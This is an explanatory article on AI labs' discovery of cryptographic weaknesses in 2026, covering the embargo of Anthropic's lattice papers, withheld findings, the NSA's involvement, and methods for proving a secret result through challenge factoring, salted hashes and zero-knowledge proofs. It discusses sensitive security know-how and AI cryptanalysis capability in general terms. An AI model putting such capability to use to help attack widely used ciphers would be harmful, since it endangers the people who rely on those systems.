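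SIKE, a post-quantum scheme for key exchange, was broken without any rumor. Its basic design dated from 2011, and on 5 July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round of evaluation. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, posted an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary computer. They published their program, other researchers soon had faster ones, and SIKE's designers accepted that the scheme was insecure. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 11 years rather than being kept secret, although part of the mathematics behind the attack had been in print since 1997.

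### What the true cases had that the false ones lacked

| Case | Largest instance shown in public | How long it took to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Schnorr, March 2021 | none | about two weeks |
| 372-qubit estimate, December 2022 | 48 bits | two weeks for most experts, seven months for a full test |
| D-Wave headlines, October 2024 | 22 or 50 bits | days |
| D-Wave and "special integers", December 2024 | 2,048 bits, with primes 2 or 6 apart | about three months |
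| Chen, April 2024 | none | eight days |
| SIKE, July 2022 | a full-size key | days |
| RSA-like system at GCHQ, 1973 | none | 4 years to rediscovery, 24 to disclosure |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM and the NSA, 1974 | none | 16 years to rediscovery, 20 to confirmation |

Of the public claims, only the one against SIKE came with a working attack on a realistic key. Skeptics could check it by running Castryck and Decru's program, without having to trust them or follow their mathematics. Schnorr was far better known in cryptography than either of them, but his reputation got him only a careful reading.

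A paper that others can check is weaker evidence, since every failed claim in the table came with one, but it does limit how long an error can go unnoticed. Schneier (2024), in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, said of Chen's case that peer review had "worked exactly the way it was supposed to". The RSA rumor came with nothing comparable to check, so the lack of a refutation by the end of November is not evidence for it.

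GCHQ and IBM showed the public neither a demonstration nor a paper. Anyone who had applied these tests in 1975 would have wrongly concluded that public-key encryption did not exist. Outsiders later learned the history from people with access, such as Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher he described. His account was easy to believe because others had rediscovered the mathematics by then. Although the tests can expose a bad claim, they miss discoveries that are kept secret. The November rumor fails all of them, as an accurate leak from GCHQ would have, so its credibility depends on its low starting probability and what the people repeating it knew.

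### How far the comparison reaches

The failed claims came directly from the researchers who made them, so everyone knew exactly what was being claimed, and the doubt was about the mathematics. In November 2026, the doubt was about whether any lab believed it had a fast factoring method, because the claim reached the public through an unknown number of retellings. Schneier's record of failed breakthroughs is little help in judging that. A lab that did believe it had such a method would be much less likely than Schnorr to be mistaken, because AI companies can have Lean check a proof, which would catch an error like the one in Chen's ninth step, and they have the computers to try an attack on a real key.

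Other rumors about the labs might be a better comparison. Aaronson took the dangerous rumors seriously partly because many earlier ones about the labs' mathematics had proved true. But he didn't list the earlier rumors, so nobody can count the ones that didn't prove true, and those are easier to forget.

Thorn's trace of the posts on X includes four claims. Anthropic's papers supported the one about lattices, and the weakness that EconoTimes reported would make the one about elliptic curves at least partly right. Nothing has appeared to support the other two, about factoring and P = NP. Two out of four would be much better than 0 out of 150, but four is a tiny sample and a vague post is easy to match with a later event. A reader in November also had no way to tell which two claims to believe.

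HAWK, the signature scheme that its designers withdrew after Anthropic's attack, is a close parallel to SIKE. Specialists thought both schemes were sound until shortly before they failed, so even a trusted scheme can fail with little warning. But SIKE's design was 11 years old and HAWK's was younger, while people have been trying to break RSA for 49 years and factoring is a much older problem. Attackers usually find the easiest weaknesses early, though AI may be changing that pattern, since models have solved problems far older than RSA.

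The AI companies' secrets have been short-lived compared with GCHQ's. OpenAI kept its proof about VP and VNP secret for 17 days. Claims about a lattice result reached X four days after Anthropic briefed outsiders on one. If EconoTimes is right, the elliptic-curve weakness dates from October, and the press had reported it by 8 December. At that rate, at least one concrete detail of a factoring method found in the early autumn, such as its running time or the size of a factored key, would probably be public by now. This inference is only moderately strong, because the known leaks don't include secrets that are still being kept. The NSA, which kept differential cryptanalysis quiet for 16 years, is also now helping to decide what the companies disclose.

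## Disclosure: what to say about a secret result and how to check it

The AI companies handled their two cryptographic secrets differently. Anthropic showed the lattice papers to outside experts on 16 November and published them, with proofs, on 30 November. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the withheld findings without giving an algorithm or a method. Much of the argument over secrecy took place before the public learned on 2 December that there was more than the lattice papers, so some critics were judging the secrecy without knowing about the other findings.

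### Whether Anthropic should have held back the lattice papers

Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said in remarks to *Nature* quoted by Tangermann that a company with a practical attack should announce the attack but keep the details secret, giving the world a "grace period" to move to something safe. This is the conventional position, and security researchers treat software bugs in much the same way. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it.

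But Yu was talking about companies that "really have a practical attack". Nobody could run the lattice attack on any machine likely to exist, so his argument gives no reason to hold those papers back. Anthropic had also published its attack on HAWK in July, which had survived two years of expert review, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. That attack endangered no one because nobody relied on HAWK yet.

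On 1 December Recht wrote that there had been "absolutely no need to embargo these results". He thought Anthropic could have posted the papers and bragged about them, and nothing would have happened. In his view, the company and its "cryptographer friends" had let the rumors grow into a panic. Aaronson considers the result far more important than Recht does, but he too didn't understand why Anthropic "didn't just release the paper once the rumors started circulating".

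The dates partly support them. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, said that Anthropic had planned to publish on Wednesday, 25 November, but postponed first to Friday because of Thanksgiving and then to Monday. His account comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the cryptocurrency site Unchained. If he is right, the *Guardian* story, Musk's post and Weis's mysterious link all appeared during the delay. Publishing on Wednesday might have reduced their effect, but it wouldn't have prevented the rumor, because the factoring claim had been on X since the 21st.

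The review was useful because checking a theorem in Lean doesn't show how many operations an attack on a real key would take. Drake said that Anthropic's estimate fell from about $2^{10{,}000}$ operations to about $2^{1{,}000}$ before publication. Either number would make an attack infeasible, but nobody could be sure on 16 November that the estimate would stop falling there. If it had dropped to $2^{100}$, Anthropic would have been glad that it hadn't posted the method. A week or so of checking seems a sensible precaution, but the extra days at the end are harder to justify, because the rumor was spreading and the attack still looked harmless.

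The embargo also leaked. Drake blamed carelessness rather than malice. He said too many people were reviewing the papers, and they discussed them on Slack instead of an encrypted messenger such as Signal. Hours before publication, Nadim Kobeissi announced that he had seen the main paper and that its result seemed to have come entirely from prompting Claude, according to Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026). A leaky embargo is probably worse than publication or silence, because outsiders learn that a secret exists while the people who know it is harmless can't explain why.

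Aaronson was in this position. He wrote that his "crime" was having "refused to lie" when commenters on his blog asked him directly. This defends his answers to those commenters better than it defends his "bombshells" post, in which he chose to raise the subject with all his readers. Saying nothing would have been awkward too, because he had answered readers' questions openly for 21 years and they might have taken a sudden refusal as confirmation.

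### How the 5 December announcement bears on Recht's criticism

Recht wrongly thought that the lattice papers were the whole secret. The companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use, and had not published them. His complaint about the lattice papers still stands, because they are harmless and unrelated to the withheld findings, so the possible danger of those findings was no reason to delay the papers.

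He blamed the panic on the embargo, but reporters would have asked whether Anthropic had anything else even if it had published the papers on 16 November. If it had already made its other discovery, it couldn't truthfully have said no. The companies dated their discoveries only to "recent months", but VandeHei wrote that the secret had held for months. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid that question when it didn't respond to Otto's inquiry about the rumors on 29 November. It could have said that the forthcoming paper endangered nobody, but it would then have been asked what else it had.

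Following Recht's advice to post and brag would be reckless if the withheld findings made an attack possible on existing computers. If a government could already afford such an attack, publishing the method would give it to every other government. If the findings turn out to need an impossibly large quantum computer, his criticism would apply to them as well. The companies have not said which is the case.

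They followed Yu's advice only in part. They announced that the weaknesses exist and kept the details secret, but they didn't say whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses in practice or when the secrecy would end.

It is hard to see how a grace period could work here. A manufacturer can often fix a software bug within 90 days, but replacing a widely used cipher takes years. The two companies expect to need until the first half of 2027 to replace it in their own systems, and the US government has set itself a deadline of 2030. A result would have to stay secret for about four years to cover the government's whole transition, but a claim about the lattice result reached X four days after the briefing at MIT.

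Google had a similar experience in March 2026, when it announced a quantum attack on elliptic-curve cryptography but withheld the algorithm. According to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. An announcement without details may therefore give defenders a head start, but nobody can say how long it will last.

The announcement also helps attackers a little, because researchers will search harder for a weakness once they know there is one. The companies may have had this in mind when they withheld their "exact discovery timelines". A rival could use a date to work out which generation of models was good enough to make the discovery, and so how soon its own models might be. Leaving out the dates also helps the companies avoid questions about how long they kept quiet.

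Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and begun adding safeguards so that their models won't help develop attacks on widely used cryptography. The safeguards may matter as much as the secrecy, because a model that has found a weakness once could probably find it again for another user who has never seen the first result.

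### Whether to stop looking

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supported careful disclosure when defenders need time to respond, but opposed slowing research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She took this position the day after the press reported that the NSA had asked for a pause. She argued that a slowdown wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, because nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few labs. She also argued that people trust modern ciphers because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break them.

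*Fortune*, which published her essay, disclosed that she co-founded Duality Technologies. The company sells homomorphic encryption, which lets computers work on data without decrypting it. Most such systems use structured lattices, so she has a commercial interest in the public trusting those lattices. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, but readers should know about it when she reassures them about the lattice papers.

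The companies cited her in their statement the next day. The Rupture Brief objected that they were using an argument for research to defend findings they kept from outsiders. This is a good objection to part of their argument, because attacks make ciphers more trustworthy when other researchers can study them, and outsiders can't study these. Her point about adversaries still applies, and the best evidence for it is that two companies found weaknesses separately within months.

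Others thought the companies should not have been looking for weaknesses at all. Lovelace, a critic of the AI industry, complained that nobody at the companies had stopped to ask, "Should we be doing this?" He objected that governments, businesses and ordinary people now have to clean up after them, and he is right that most of the work falls on others. But the weaknesses existed before the companies looked, and a company that never tested its model on ciphers wouldn't know what its customers could do with it. The companies gave this as one of their reasons for testing.

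Intelligence officials fear theft by China, and the best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been worked out. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends largely on how far behind the competitors are. If they are 90 days behind, as one of Reuters' sources suggested, a two-month pause uses up most of the time in which American researchers could find a weakness first and warn people. If they are several years behind, a pause does little harm and leaves less to steal. Outsiders don't know how large the gap is in cryptanalysis, and it may differ from the gap in other subjects. VandeHei also couldn't establish whether all the companies had stopped.

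### How to prove a result without publishing it

A company that could factor RSA-2048 keys could easily prove it by posting the two prime factors of the challenge number called RSA-2048, which anyone could multiply to check. Posting them would reveal nothing about the method. But it would show everyone that RSA keys of that size were no longer safe, which the company might want to keep secret until people had replaced them.

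The company could avoid this by giving a private demonstration. A panel of outside cryptographers could generate a new number, keep its primes secret, and ask the company to factor it. This would rule out easy numbers like the D-Wave team's "special integers".

A time limit would also help. The number field sieve would take about 900 GPU-years to factor a 1,024-bit number, so doing it in an hour would need about eight million GPUs. A company that returned the primes within an hour would almost certainly have a better method. The panel could also try numbers of different lengths to see how quickly the running time grows. Doubling the length would multiply the time by about 8 if the time grew as the cube of the length, and by about 1,000 if it grew as the tenth power.

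The same idea works for other ciphers and signatures. The panel could create a new key pair, give the company the public key, and ask it to sign a sentence the panel chooses. But a demonstration is possible only if the attack is practical, at least on small keys, so Anthropic couldn't have used one to prove its lattice result.

A hash instead proves that someone had a particular text by a particular date. Hoskinson's hash of the lattice paper's title did this, but Michael DeBono's AI models could guess the title, which has only 16 words. If a guesser could narrow each word to four possibilities, a generous assumption for a paper whose subject was already rumored, there would be $4^{16}$, or about 4.3 billion, titles to try, which a single GPU can hash in seconds.

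Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a long random string to the title before hashing it, and keeping the string secret until the paper appeared. With 128 random bits, a guesser who already had the right title would still have about $2^{128}$ strings to try. This precaution matters even more for a short text. If a company hashed only the name of a broken cipher, anyone could identify the cipher by hashing the names of all those in common use.

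The companies could have published such a hash on 5 December, covering their papers, the names of the affected algorithms and their estimates of the resources an attack would require, but their statement didn't include one. The hash would have revealed nothing to attackers. Once the companies released the documents, everyone could have checked whether their private estimates had matched their public reassurance. The hash wouldn't have shown that the mathematics was correct, though, because a false proof can also be hashed.

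A zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim is true without revealing why. *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs* (Bernstein and Gregory, 2026) explains a version from the 1980s that uses coloring. Suppose Alice has colored a map with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match, and she wants to convince Bob without showing him the coloring. She swaps the colors at random, so that red might become blue everywhere, and locks each country's color in a separate box. Bob picks a border, and Alice opens only the two boxes for the countries on either side. He sees two different colors, but because of the random swap, he learns nothing about her original coloring.

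They then repeat the procedure with a new random swap. If Alice is lying, at least one border has the same color on both sides, so on a map with ten borders Bob has at least a 1 in 10 chance of catching her in each round. The number of rounds is the square of the number of borders, which is 100 here. A lying Alice would pass all of them with a probability of at most $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

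This method works for more than maps, because mathematicians can translate any claim with a reasonably short, checkable proof into a coloring problem of this kind. A computer can check a Lean proof, so a company could in principle show that it had one without revealing any of it. Real systems use much more efficient methods than locked boxes, but applying them to a large Lean proof might still take a lot of computing.

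In March, Google used a zero-knowledge proof to support its claim that a quantum computer with 1,175 logical qubits could break a form of elliptic-curve cryptography using somewhat more than two million Toffoli gates. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan soon discovered that Google's proof system could also "prove" false claims, Bischoff reported. It accepted an attack that used no Toffoli gates, which is impossible. Google corrected the system in mid-April. Because of the flaw, the original proof was not evidence for Google's claim, though the claim could still be true.

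A zero-knowledge proof hides the reasoning but not the claim, and the companies wanted to hide the claim too. To prove that they could break a particular cipher, they would have to name it. They could instead prove something vaguer, such as that they could break at least one of ten listed ciphers in fewer than $2^{80}$ operations. Cryptographers know how to build such proofs, but the companies would still have to reveal roughly how serious the attack was. They would also need a formal proof that the attack works, which many good attacks lack.

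### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

In practice, the lattice papers went to human reviewers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group grew out of an effort by Giacomo Fenzi and Alessandro Chiesa, of the Swiss university EPFL, to connect AI labs with NIST and academic researchers, according to Drake in Basis Desk. About 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent out a package of roughly 26 results.

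On its website, CIRG offers advice on disclosing a break, communicating with the people it affects, and planning for the failure of a cipher. Its 21 members serve in a personal capacity. Many are lattice specialists, including Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Others know RSA well. Nadia Heninger helped set the RSA-250 record, and Dan Boneh of Stanford wrote a widely read survey of attacks on RSA. The group would therefore be well qualified to judge a claimed factoring method.

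Weis wrote that it was "not an Anthropic group" and that his link to its website was not meant as an "intentional vague post". But the group has ties to the company. Chiesa and Fenzi were among the outside researchers who co-wrote Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), which appeared two weeks before the company shared the lattice results. That project uses a kind of zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular AI model. Working with Anthropic doesn't make them unreliable, and few people have the necessary expertise, but it would be better if the group explained how it handles such connections. When Otto looked at the website in November, it also didn't explain how the group chose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

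In its first statement, published with the lattice papers on 30 November, CIRG welcomed the research but judged that the attack needed far too many computing resources to threaten current standards. It also asked AI labs to report their failures: what they had tried to break, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had put into each. If a lab had searched for a better factoring method for a year, using a million GPU-hours, and found nothing, its report would be real evidence that RSA is strong and would have been a good answer to the rumor.

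If the labs listed every system their models had failed to break while keeping a success secret, readers could work out which systems the models had broken. The labs may therefore have to publish their failures before they have a success to hide, or wait until they have disclosed it.

Reviewers also can't check what a company doesn't show them. The group could study Anthropic's quantum attack, but it had to take Anthropic's word that the company had found no better attacks on lattice ciphers with ordinary computers. The group's statement did not mention the withheld findings, and its members may not have known about them. Five days later, the companies' statement mentioned consultations with the US government but no outside reviewers.

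Adding reviewers makes a leak more likely. If each reviewer had a hypothetical 3 percent chance of leaking something, a group of five would have about a 14 percent chance of a leak, and a group of 20 about 46 percent. For a dangerous result, a smaller group might therefore be better, even if the public trusts that group less. Drake still considered the lattice review worthwhile, and he said the organizers wanted to turn the group into an independent nonprofit.

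### The cost of leaving the details with a few people

The Rupture Brief described knowledge of the internet's weak points as "the private holding of two AI labs" and the officials they consult, but the NCSC and Cloudflare's chief executive had also received briefings. Most of the people who run encrypted systems have not, so they have to decide what to replace without knowing which part is weak.

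Suppose a hospital uses RSA for its website and elliptic curves for its staff's remote access, and can replace only one in 2027. If it knew that one had a serious weakness, it would replace that one. Without that information, it has to choose by other criteria and may spend the year on the wrong one. The two companies know what they found, so they can fix their own most exposed systems first.

Secrecy also prevents other researchers from helping. They can't check whether the companies have underestimated an attack, find an easy way to block it, or test whether a similar weakness affects a cipher that the companies didn't consider. Public confidence in NIST's post-quantum standards now depends partly on the companies' assurance that those standards don't share the weaknesses, and outsiders can't verify that assurance.

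People who know about a secret result may also be tempted to profit from it or to prolong the secrecy. Someone who had heard about the findings in November could have sold bitcoin before the American warning, whether or not anybody did. The NSA, which also breaks codes, has a reason to want the findings kept secret for longer than ordinary users would.

VandeHei reported that the NSA already examines unreleased AI models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approved of how the government and the companies had cooperated. Their decisions may well have been good, but the public can't judge them until somebody releases the details, and the companies have set no date for doing so.
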